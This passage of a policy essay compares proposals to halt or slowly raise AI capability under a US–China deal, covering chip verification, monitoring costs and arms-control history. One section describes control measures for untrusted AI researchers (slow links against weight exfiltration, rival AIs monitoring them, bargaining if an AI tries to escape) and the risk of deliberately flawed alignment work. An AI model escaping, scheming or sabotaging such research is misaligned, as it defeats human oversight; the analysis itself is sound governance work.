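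The draft sets no end date. Governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of several years' success, experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence, controls on misuse were strong, and a single cautious project under international supervision was ready to go ahead. Agreement among experts would be very hard to reach, given how far apart they are now. A government that wanted to prolong the halt could probably always find some unconvinced experts.

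Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign a deal. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, as arms control treaties often have, and adding the more demanding parts later.

### Why stop instead of slowing down

The argument for a halt starts with the question of how much risk is acceptable. Many AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and MIRI's researchers think it is much higher. Scher and colleagues point out that governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants to prevent accidents that would kill far fewer people and are hundreds of times less likely than 10%.

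Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so Scher and colleagues want a halt well before that point. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. The same is true of a model that can do much of the work of AI research, because it could find algorithms that get round the limits on hardware.

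This was easier to satisfy in November 2025 than it is now. The draft leaves existing models in use, and by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. A halt starting today would probably need some of the controls on running models that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

They think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short. Because nobody knows how hard alignment is, they would prepare for a long halt, which leaders could always shorten.

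Nate Soares of MIRI, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sees the slow climb mainly as a possible route to a halt. In remarks Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), he calls it the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen but doubts that it would work as written. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be to back off from building superintelligence with anything like modern methods, but that people would be unlikely to accept it. If they were unusually competent and lucky, though, the climb might produce evidence that persuaded leaders to stop, and he thinks a halt could succeed.

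The climb would make that switch fairly easy. Governments would already know where the chips were and have inspectors in the data centres, so they would only have to stop raising the ceiling. The politics would be harder, since by then companies and voters would have got used to better AI every year.

### Where the two plans part

Both plans start with finding the chips and putting them under inspection. They diverge when the slow climb raises the ceiling.

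#### Whether AI can help with alignment

Kokotajlo thinks that ten years would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, each as good as a human expert and a hundred times as fast, could solve the problem in a few years, provided they were honestly trying to. So the timetable for a slow climb depends on AI doing most of the research.

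Because these AIs might not be trustworthy at first, the authors would keep them in data centres with connections so slow that smuggling out a model's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything they did and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers would test the defences with AIs acting as misaligned ones. If an AI tried to escape anyway, the people running it would be ready to bargain with it. Alexander concedes that none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan pauses AI progress at the level of human experts.

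Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can be useful enough at a safe level of capability. Early human-level AIs may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and AIs that could would be more dangerous to create. The AIs would also have to be aligned already, or controlled well enough that people could get honest work out of them. They think either is unlikely and hard to confirm.

Guards and monitors may stop an AI from escaping, but they don't show whether its research is right. An alignment method could be subtly wrong, by accident or design, and still convince the people checking it. Publishing everything would help, because thousands of outsiders and rival AIs could look for mistakes. It would help less if they all shared the same mistake, which Soares seems to expect.

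#### Whether capability should grow during the deal

Supporters of the climb want the deal to produce useful research even if it fails early. If it collapsed after three years, a halt would have given the world three years of research done mostly by humans. The climb would have added three years of work by better AI, and researchers would have studied systems closer to the dangerous kind.

But any decision to raise the ceiling could be wrong. In one critic's scenario, from a forum discussion of the plan with the AI Futures Project, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that supposedly makes its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that it also makes the AI smarter. America's regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time it gets an answer from India, companies in Europe and the United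 States have probably copied the method, and a month later tests suggest that it may be making models more inclined to scheme. The critic thought that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, and preferred controls on chips and factories because they are physical.

A full halt has a simpler rule for training than a slow climb does, but its ban on research requires much the same judgements. Somebody still has to decide whether a paper on more efficient software counts as forbidden AI research.

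The plans also differ over new ideas, which the climb makes researchers publish and the halt tries to stop anyone from having. Another critic in the discussion feared that somebody would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, where no inspector would find it. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has accepted that slowing algorithms will depend mostly on regulation, since openness alone won't discourage companies enough. Another participant pointed out that if Washington and Beijing kept such discoveries between themselves, both governments would know how to build superintelligence with few chips, and either could do it in secret.

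A critic in the same discussion proposed a more drastic halt, in which governments would destroy many existing chips and the factories and machines that make them. The critic thought the industry would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild, leaving time to revive a broken deal. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as the climb or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more if nobody else was making progress. Scher and colleagues had also considered dismantling the supply chain, but decided against it so that people could keep using the AI they have.

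The AI Futures Project's position is closer to MIRI's than the two timetables suggest. One of the project's authors said in the discussion that a halt "might even be better" than their own plan.

#### How long the deal can hold

The slow-climb proposal predicts that any deal will weaken eventually, as arms control treaties have, so it aims to finish the climb within a decade or two. Scher and colleagues concede that their deal might also fail, but they want a framework that can last as long as the problem does.

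Which deal is safer depends on how likely it is to collapse each year, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a climb takes 10 years and has an 80% chance of ending safely if the deal lasts, while a halt takes 30 years and has a 98% chance. If either deal collapses early, the race that follows has a 30% chance of ending safely. With a 5% chance of collapse each year, the climb ends safely 60% of the time and the halt 45%. With a 1% chance, the figures are 75% for the climb and 80% for the halt. The two are equally likely to end safely when the yearly chance of collapse is about 1.5%.

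Someone who doubts that AI can do alignment research might give the slow climb only a 50% chance of success, even if the deal lasts. On that estimate, the halt is better unless the deal has more than about a 6% chance of collapsing each year. So two people who agree on how fragile treaties are could still choose different plans, because one has more confidence in AI's ability to do alignment research.

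### Who keeps the lead

Both plans offer governments a way out of a shared danger. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a shared danger doesn't settle who ends up with the power. The two governments would still have to decide who keeps the technological lead, who sets the ceiling, who inspects sites linked to the military and how to divide the gains. The slow climb appeals to Beijing because it gives China American algorithms and time to catch up, and Friedman thinks Washington would reject it for those same reasons. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment.

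In the earlier example, a race that the United States had an 80% chance of winning was worth about 66 points to it and 22 to China. Suppose a deal removes the 20% chance of catastrophe and leaves 110 points to divide, the same total as a race that ends safely (100 for the winner and 10 for the loser). Both countries then gain if the United States gets between 66 and 88 points. The danger therefore leaves room for a bargain, but the United States would accept an even split of 55 each only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 33%.

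Distrust narrows the range of divisions that both countries would accept. Suppose a country that keeps the deal while the other cheats ends up with 10. If each is 90% sure the other will keep the deal, the American share has to be between 72 and 86. If each is less than about 76% sure, no division satisfies both. Inspections widen the range again by making cheating riskier, but they don't determine where in the range the two governments should settle.

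Alexander answers that powerful AI would create enough wealth to satisfy everyone. In the example, if the deal were worth 140 points in total, an even split would give the United States 70, which is better than racing. This works less well for military power than for money, because military power depends on being ahead of somebody. Alexander points out that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years and could crush its rival. The plan therefore has both countries limit their growth, and they would have to negotiate those limits too.

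The two countries might compromise by sharing all their safety research while the United States keeps more of the chips. China might accept that for a few years if the gap shrank on a fixed schedule, but American politicians would then be agreeing to give up their country's lead by a known date.

A halt has the same problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead in a halt. If Washington and Beijing both had to agree to end it, either could prolong it by refusing, and the side that expected to lose a new race would have good reason to refuse.

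Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan before publication, thinks that describing a race with China at all makes bargaining harder. If the winner would lose control of its AI, the lead is worth much less than politicians believe. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right, but said he wanted to start from how people in Washington already think. The example partly supports Ngo, because a government that fears the race more will settle for a smaller share.

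Voters may object too. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz can't imagine Canadians letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if Canada were chosen because the United States could easily seize it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a government frightened enough to make a deal with China would take over the AI companies first. Mowshowitz replies to such doubts that policies often look hopeless until the reasons for them become compelling, and that anyone who thinks the plan is impossible should propose another.

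### Monitoring and the concentration of power

A system that tracks every large group of chips and monitors researchers could be useful to a dictator. Under the slow climb, two governments would also be able to switch off most of the world's new computing power. Other countries would get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but no real vote.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but argue that a race is worse. If someone builds a superintelligence that obeys them, as few as one to ten people might control it, with little public oversight. They add that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow powers shared between several countries would limit abuse. The AI Futures Project relies more on openness. If companies have to publish how they train their models, courts and legislatures can see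 what a president or chief executive is doing with AI, and it would be easier to catch a regulator punishing one company for something it allows another to do.

These replies are persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is close. The journalist Timothy Lee, also quoted by Mowshowitz, doesn't believe in a nearly all-powerful AI and finds the scenario implausible. If he is right, people would lose real freedom to the monitoring for protection from a threat that wasn't coming. Mowshowitz thinks Lee is wrong, but agrees that people who share Lee's view should oppose the plan.

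A halt would intrude more on researchers, because governments would restrict and check what they investigate, while a slow climb would intrude more on companies, which would lose nearly all their trade secrets.

### The cost of waiting

Either plan would delay medicines and other benefits that faster AI might bring. The slow-climb proposal describes this delay as short and hardly noticeable. In its scenario, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37. Governments eventually cap growth at one doubling a year. These forecasts depend on AI and robots replacing people at almost everything. If AI turns out to be less useful than that, a slowdown would delay fewer benefits, but there would also be less reason to have one.

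A halt would sacrifice more than a slow climb, because general AI would stay roughly where it is. Kokotajlo thinks that even without further progress, today's models would change the world over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did. Scher and colleagues would also allow new AI for particular purposes. But patients whose cures depended on a more capable general AI would have to wait, perhaps for decades.

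Waiting is also dangerous. Alexander mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which better AI might help to prevent. As alignment research continues, the risk from AI falls while the chance that one of these disasters has already happened rises, so at some point further delay does more harm than good. He thinks that point is decades rather than centuries away.

The financial costs would come much sooner. In the forum discussion, the critic who wanted to dismantle the chip industry guessed that just announcing the slow climb would make the stock market fall 30 to 50% as much as his own proposal would. Another participant thought this estimate was too high, because investors would expect progress to resume. Even a smaller crash would hit pensions and company profits within days, years before a government could show voters that the deal had made anyone safer.

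## Whether cheating could be detected in time

No government will agree to slow down if it thinks its rival can cheat unnoticed. Inspectors can miss some violations as long as they catch serious ones early enough for the honest side to respond before the cheater gains a decisive advantage.

American officials used a similar test for nuclear arms control. The economist Gan (2026) notes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a US assessment of the START treaty treated three tasks separately: collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. For AI, judging whether cheating matters could take the longest, because a dangerous gain in capability is much harder to recognise than a missile launch.

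A cheater would also need time to turn a better AI into power. If that meant building robots and drone armies, other countries would probably see the factories and could bomb them. Hacking needs no factories, so it would give much less warning.

### The available checks

Six kinds of check could work together. Some rely on methods that governments already use, and others need technology that is still in development.

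| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Chips smuggled or resold before the deal | Records exist, but the rivals don't inspect factories together |
| Power use and satellite images | Large data centres | Small scattered sites, and what any site is computing | In use, with wide margins of error |
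| Inspectors on site | Whether the declared chips are there | Sites that nobody declared | Familiar from other treaties, but with no agreed rules for AI |
| Monitoring of what chips compute | Banned training on declared chips | Hidden chips and skilled tampering | Mostly needs development |
| Intelligence services | Secret orders, purchases and sites | Small, disciplined projects | In use |
| Whistleblowers | What a project is for and who ordered it | Projects with loyal or frightened staff | Possible now, but needs better legal protection |

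Tracking chips from the factory is more promising than searching for secret data centres, because developers are learning to make many small sites work as one. Chips could also report their approximate location, signing each report with a secret key. Inspectors would not need to visit, but anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location.

Chip smuggling shows how incomplete sales records can be. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) describes smugglers relabelling shipments as tea or toys. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 Nvidia H100s. In 2024 the founder of a Chinese start-up estimated that China had more than 100,000 H100s despite the export controls. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests a Singaporean cloud company has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported.

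Under a deal, both governments would help look for hidden chips, which China has little reason to do now. But a government could hide chips better than a smuggler could. Epoch AI estimates smuggling in two ways, from chips that leave legitimate supply chains and from chips on sale inside China. A government hiding its own chips would not put them on sale, so only the first method would still work.

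Analysts can use satellite images to count and measure a data centre's cooling fans, then estimate its cooling capacity and from that its power use. But the true cooling capacity may be twice or half the estimate. That is accurate enough to find a huge site, but not to detect the removal of 1% of its chips.

The least developed check is monitoring what the chips compute. Scott Alexander, who has recommended grants to groups building the technology, says in *Introducing Plan A* that it could be ready in one to two years. Friedman is less optimistic, noting that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on inspection, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Rodriguez and Cox mention several devices that engineers still have to build, including kits that would limit existing chips to serving customers. *Verification methods for international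 AI agreements* (2024) adds that nobody yet knows how well some of the hardware methods work in practice, and recommends that teams of testers try to defeat them.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It finds that even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and some with existing hardware. This doesn't really conflict with Friedman's criticism, because he is discussing a plan to account for about 99% of the world's AI compute within roughly three years, and a narrower agreement would be much easier to check.

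Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If three independent checks each had a 40% chance of finding a secret project in a year, the chance that at least one found it would be 78% in the first year and 95% within two years. The 40% figure is invented, and the calculation holds only if the checks are independent. If all three started from the same false list of chips, they could all miss the project.

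### How much a hidden project could do

The authors of *AI 2040* have given several estimates for covert projects. They are easy to confuse, because each measures something different.

| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | Share of existing chips that the two governments could locate |
| About 0.5% | Median estimate of the share of world compute that a competent Chinese covert project could divert |
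| About 500,000 H100-equivalents | Size of the covert project in one version of the story, when the world has about 200 million |
| About 10% | Chance that such a project would surpass top human experts, undetected, before 2040 |
| About 20% | Chance that a covert project would overtake the legal projects within ten years, or get close enough to force their hand |

If the governments locate 98.5% of 200 million chips, a cheater could be hiding at most the missing 1.5%, or 3 million chips. The median estimate of 0.5% would be 1 million chips. The story's figure of 500,000 is only 0.25% of 200 million, but it would match the median estimate if the cheater diverted its chips earlier, when the world had about 100 million.

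The two probabilities differ partly because they count different outcomes. A project that inspectors found only when it was close to overtaking the legal ones would count towards the 20% but not the 10%. The 10% also comes from the team's modelling, while the 20% is one author's overall judgement, which can allow for mistakes in the model. The two estimates may be further apart than they look, because the 10% seems to assume that somebody tries to cheat, while the 20% should allow for the possibility that nobody does.

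A covert project would probably be slow, mainly because it would lack compute. In the story, about half of the 200 million chips are used for AI research, so the project has about one two-hundredth of the world's research compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes in his own model, the project would work at about 7% of the speed of the whole legal effort, taking about 14 years to do what everyone else could do in one. The authors also expect monitoring to make it very hard for the project to use the best legal AIs for its research.

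*Introducing Plan A* gives a similar timescale. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country that hid 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That would give inspectors a lot of time to find a covert project, though less if the project could copy the legal laboratories' research. The paper also predicts that better lie detectors and monitoring technology will rule out a covert project by 2040, which depends on future inventions.

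### How better algorithms help a cheat

Better algorithms let a cheater do more with the same hidden chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, 500,000 hidden chips could do after four years what would take about 40 million today. The legal projects would improve too, so the cheater wouldn't necessarily overtake them, but it would reach any fixed level of danger much sooner.

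Alexander thinks that once university-level hardware can train a dangerous AI, no deal can work without trust, because any country could hide a few scattered supercomputers. The slow climb plan therefore relies as much as possible on adding more chips, which guards can protect, rather than on new algorithms, which spread.

But the inspectors' job gets harder as the number of chips in the world grows. To rule out a hidden stock of 500,000 chips when the world has 200 million, they have to account for 99.75% of the total. If the world had 2 billion, they would have to account for 99.975%.

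### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan finds that if both countries stop making AI more capable but keep accumulating chips, the time available to respond to cheating gets shorter every month.

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, which implies that about 80% of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader's ideas. Compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year.

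Suppose the follower secretly resumes its research two years into the pause. It is as far behind as when the pause began but has far more compute, so it catches up in 5.7 months instead of 12.

#### What monitoring costs

Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. He assumes that each country values survival at 1 and full control over AI's strategic power at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both do. After subtracting the cost of developing AI or pausing, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the deal, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, 1.0 if both race openly and 0.6 if it keeps the deal while its rival cheats.

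With these values, the detection formula given earlier requires a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. Let w be the number of months before the follower catches up, and m the average number of times a month that the monitoring would expose a cheat. The chance of catching the cheat in time is

1 − e^(−mw)

When w is 12, the monthly chance of exposing a cheat, m, has to be about 0.032, so exposure would take 31 months on average. A smaller w requires a higher m, and monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times m. Neither country will accept a loss of more than 1.5, because that is all it gains from a deal compared with an open race.

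| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 just before the end of the 19th month, and from then on the deal is no longer worthwhile. If monitoring cost half as much, the deal could last almost 32 months, but at double the cost it could never start. Either a two-month delay in responding or compute doubling every three months instead of six would bring the end forward to month 10.9. If both countries also committed to the same safety research, the deal would be worth more to them and could last until month 25.5.

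#### When the rivals are closer

A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. A deal would then be possible only if monitoring cost less than in Gan's main example. If the rivals were level, any secret advance would put the cheater ahead, so the prospects for a deal would depend on how big a lead is decisive. If it took a 12-month lead, a deal could last about a year, but if six months were enough, a deal could not start.

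#### How far to trust the result

The slow climb includes a five-year pause, far longer than any of these deals. But Gan chose the values and the monitoring cost as illustrations, and his dates aren't forecasts. His cheater also restarts its whole normal research programme, whereas the covert project in *AI 2040* has a fraction of 1% of the world's compute. Secretly restarting a national programme would be very hard if inspectors were monitoring the declared data centres. The result is most worrying for a deal under which inspectors can count chips but can't tell what they are being used for.

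Gan also treats the follower overtaking the paused leader as a decisive loss for the leader. But in his own simulation, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause still reaches the most advanced AI first, at month 39.6, because the follower has nobody left to copy. If all that matters is who reaches the most advanced AI first, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating.

The model may be too optimistic in other ways. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of going undetected. Cutting that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times what either country would pay. Gan also assumes there are no false alarms.

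The threat to restart the race has to be believable too. Gan reruns the game with the risks from his simulation, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time and a full pause 2.3% of the time. These risks make a deal attractive, but they also mean the leader would rather let the follower win than resume the race, so its threat deters nobody. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and after about six months the threat becomes believable. The deal then works only until month 10.4.

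### Locking the chips

If a deal only monitors chips, a government can still use those chips for banned work. It could prepare a training run in secret and then start it on its declared chips. Its rival might find out the same day, but the cheater would already be using some of the largest data centres in the world.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips that could enforce a deal themselves. Each device would contain a small extra processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could prove what the AI chip had done, or enforce agreed rules on its future use. To break those rules, a government would have to defeat the protection on thousands of devices designed to disable themselves if tampered with.

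Locks that a cheater must defeat before training could give its rival more time to respond. Suppose the cheater needs six months of training to gain a decisive advantage, and the rival needs eight months to respond. Without the locks, the rival would be too late even if it detected the training immediately. If defeating the locks took four months and the rival noticed at the start, it would have ten months, enough to respond.

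Inspectors would still have to look for secret factories and old stockpiles, since chips from those sources may not have locks. A cheater might also interfere with devices during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of perhaps one in every thousand finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the chance of finding at least one would be 63%, but with only 100 compromised, it would be under 10%. Secretly training a large model would take many compromised chips, while stealing a powerful model might take only one.

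The rivals would also have to trust the design. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, and China would worry about planted weaknesses here too. One answer is to put two processors in each device, one from each side, and lock the device if their outputs differ. To make this possible, Aarne and Petrie would accept security features that add, for example, 10% to costs instead of 5%. They think existing security chips could provide a temporary standard, but that most are not secure enough for a lasting agreement between rivals.

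### What inspections give away

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to show that a country is complying can also threaten its security, since inspectors may learn things that help its rival win a war. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection can show compliance without revealing too much. Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, so this security risk would be in addition to those.

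Inspectors at AI sites might learn how to copy a model, which military projects use it, or where an attack on a data centre would do the most damage. Friedman doubts that any inspection system can work without trust, because each government still has to trust the inspectors, the equipment and its rival's promise not to use visits for spying.

One of *AI 2040*'s authors has estimated what different levels of openness would reveal to a covert project and to people trying to judge whether AI is safe.

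| Policy | Algorithms and data leaked | Model weights leaked | Total progress a covert project could use | Safety information reaching outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish research but protect weights | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors send out agreed findings | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors send out almost nothing | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

(The original labels the two leak columns as the share "defended", and gives the weights as 90%, 99% and 99.9%. The totals add up only if the figures for algorithms and data are really the share leaked.)

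These are rough guesses, but they show why the choice is hard. Publishing research helps outsiders find safety problems, but it also gives a covert project more than five times as much help as near-total secrecy would. Publishing avoids part of Coe and Vaynman's problem, because an inspector can't steal research that anyone can read, but it doesn't hide military uses or a data centre's weak points from inspectors.

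Monitoring devices might eventually be able to confirm that a data centre is obeying the rules without revealing anything else. Until then, a government may refuse inspections for honest reasons, and its rival can't easily tell those from a plan to cheat.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

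The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its bioweapons programme, much of it behind an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected the real cause but couldn't prove it. Western governments got their first detailed inside account in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

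Biological weapons are easier to hide than large data centres, because a laboratory making them can look much like one making vaccines. The West could also survive finding out late about the Soviet programme, because the United States still had its nuclear weapons and Moscow never came close to a decisive advantage. Pasechnik defected 17 years after the treaty opened for signature, and a warning that slow would come too late if a hidden AI project needs only a little more than a decade.

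## Whether a deal would last long enough

The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention while remaining a party to it, but agreements can also fail openly. One government may announce that it is leaving and race from the position it then holds, which is called breakout. Or both governments may stay in while inspections lapse and exceptions accumulate, until the limits no longer restrict anybody. Better inspectors can't prevent either kind of open failure because, as Friedman points out, monitoring can show whether a government has broken a rule, but it doesn't give governments a reason to keep accepting the rules as technology, leaders and relative power change.

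One of *AI 2040*'s authors thinks the deal failing is a bigger danger than covert projects. The author gives the deal about a 50% chance of breaking down or badly degrading within ten years, compared with about a 20% chance of being overtaken by a covert project, and expects a breakdown to be only slightly less bad than being overtaken.

### The commitment problem

James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* describes a basic reason why agreements between rivals fail. A state that is getting stronger can promise not to use its future strength to demand better terms, but nobody can hold it to that promise later. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now, while it still has the advantage, even though both would do better under a lasting settlement. This commitment problem can arise even when governments know everything about each other's weapons, so inspections don't solve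 it.

Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargaining breaks down when power shifts quickly and by more than the two sides save by not fighting.

The earlier example of a race that the United States had an 80% chance of winning can show how this works. Racing was worth about 66 points to the United States and 22 to China, and a deal that removed the risk of catastrophe left 110 to divide, so the deal saved 22. Suppose the United States gets 75 of those points and China gets 35, but the deal also lets China catch up until it would have a 60% chance of winning a race. Racing would then be worth 51 to China, which could refuse to continue for less. The United States would be left with at most 59, so it would have done better to race at the start. If China only drew level, it could demand 44, and the United States would roughly break even. (This ignores anything the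 United States gained before China reopened the terms.)

The slow climb involves such a shift. In his essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson puts the United States at 80% of world compute and China at 8% before the deal. By 2040 their shares are 35% and 20%, and China can read all the published algorithms. He worries that if the deal then broke down, China would be much more likely to win the race than it is today. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, suspects that China would want a slowdown because it is behind in models and hardware and could try to speed up while everyone else slowed down.

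Keeping the two countries' relative positions fixed would avoid such a shift, but it would also take away much of China's reason to join.

### How likely a collapse is

According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 48% chance that its own deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The estimate covers both a deal that dissolves and one that formally survives but stops working well. One of the scenario's authors puts the combined risk at 35 to 40% in the first five years, split about equally between the two, and warns that the uncertainty is large. These figures are judgements, so their reliability depends on the reasoning behind them.

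If the ten-year risk is 50% and every year is equally dangerous, the yearly risk h satisfies

(1 − h)^10 = 0.5

which makes h about 6.7%. The deal then has a 71% chance of lasting 5 years, a 50% chance of lasting 10 and an 18% chance of lasting 25.

The five-year estimate doesn't quite fit a constant risk. It implies a yearly risk of 8 to 10% for the first five years, which leaves only about 4% a year for the second five. If the risk then stayed at about 4%, the chance of a deal lasting 25 years would be about 26%. That is still low, but it suggests that a deal that survived its first few years might be more likely to last than a constant risk implies.

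#### Why this favours finishing early

If a deal has a 6.7% chance of collapsing each year, a 10-year plan has an even chance of finishing before the deal fails, and a 25-year halt probably won't finish. In the earlier comparison, a 10-year climb and a 30-year halt were equally likely to end safely when the yearly risk of collapse was about 1.5%. At 6.7%, the climb ends safely 55% of the time and the halt less than 40%.

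That comparison assumes that both deals are equally fragile. One of *AI 2040*'s authors guesses that a halt would fail sooner than a slowdown, because better AI could help governments develop technology that stabilises the deal, but isn't confident, since better AI could also destabilise it. The plan also argues, according to Mowshowitz, that people are more likely to keep supporting a deal if it keeps benefiting them. A critic replied on a forum that moving closer to dangerous capabilities might weaken the deal, because governments would have passed a natural stopping point. A rule against new models is easier to defend than a ceiling that officials raise every year.

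Mowshowitz notes that Raymond Arnold, who works on the forum LessWrong, has stressed how much the choice among the slow climbs and halts depends on how long a deal would hold. Someone who expects it to hold for 50 years can wait for near-certainty about alignment, but someone who expects ten has to get useful safety work done in that time, even if that means training more capable AI than they would like.

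### What happened to earlier agreements

| Agreement | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan left after failing to get equal limits |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States left to build missile defences |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States left, accusing Russia of cheating |
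| START | 1994–2009 | Expired on schedule, with a successor following in 2011 |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | A new American president left |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1970 to today | Still in force, though North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |

The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Britain, the United States and Japan battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Japanese nationalists resented their country's smaller share. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would withdraw, and it was well into designing the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, by the time the limits ended.

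The ABM Treaty survived a serious violation. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that the treaty didn't allow, and admitted the violation in 1989. When the United States left the treaty in 2002, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and a much weaker Russia could do little to stop it. This looks like a commitment problem, since the American promise of 1972 didn't bind a later government that needed the treaty less. The treaty was still useful for a long time. Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* credits it with guiding American missile defence policy for more than two decades.

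The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing one. The treaty had a commission for such disputes, but Deep Cuts judges it ultimately ineffective. Washington also complained that China, which had never signed, was free to build the banned missiles. A slowdown that left out a capable third country could draw the same complaint.

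START took nine years to negotiate, according to MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its successor, New START, was suspended in 2023. *Introducing Plan A* blames tensions over Ukraine, while CENJOWS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, treats the suspension as part of a wider breakdown of arms control under great-power competition. When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the American and Russian strategic arsenals had no binding limit for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The NPT After New York*. A dispute unrelated to AI, such as a crisis over Taiwan, could similarly end an AI agreement that both sides were keeping.

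The Iran nuclear deal is the most worrying precedent for anyone who relies on verification. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) recounts that American diplomats helped negotiate the deal in 2015 and the first Trump administration abandoned it. International inspectors had kept reporting that Iran was meeting its nuclear commitments.

The NPT has lasted much longer, although its review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without consensus. The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bans the other members from having them, but many of those members had no plans to build any or had the protection of a nuclear ally. India, Pakistan and Israel, which did want nuclear weapons, never joined. An AI deal would have to restrain the two countries that most want the technology.

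#### Who breaks agreements

The National Institute for Public Policy thinks an AI deal would bind only the United States, because American courts would enforce it while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. The institute compares this to Germany's treatment of the disarmament terms in the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet behaviour under nuclear arms control. Germany did secretly evade those terms for years before Hitler openly rejected them in 1935, and the Soviet record on biological weapons was worse.

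Governments also leave agreements openly. *Nuclear Boomerang*, from the Moscow think tank the Russian International Affairs Council, lists American exits from the ABM Treaty in 2002, the Iran deal in 2018 and the INF Treaty in 2019. The list leaves out Russia's alleged violations, but nobody disputes the dates. American officials can find plenty of reasons in this history to fear secret Chinese cheating, and Chinese officials as many to fear that the next American president will withdraw from a deal.

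#### How much the history proves

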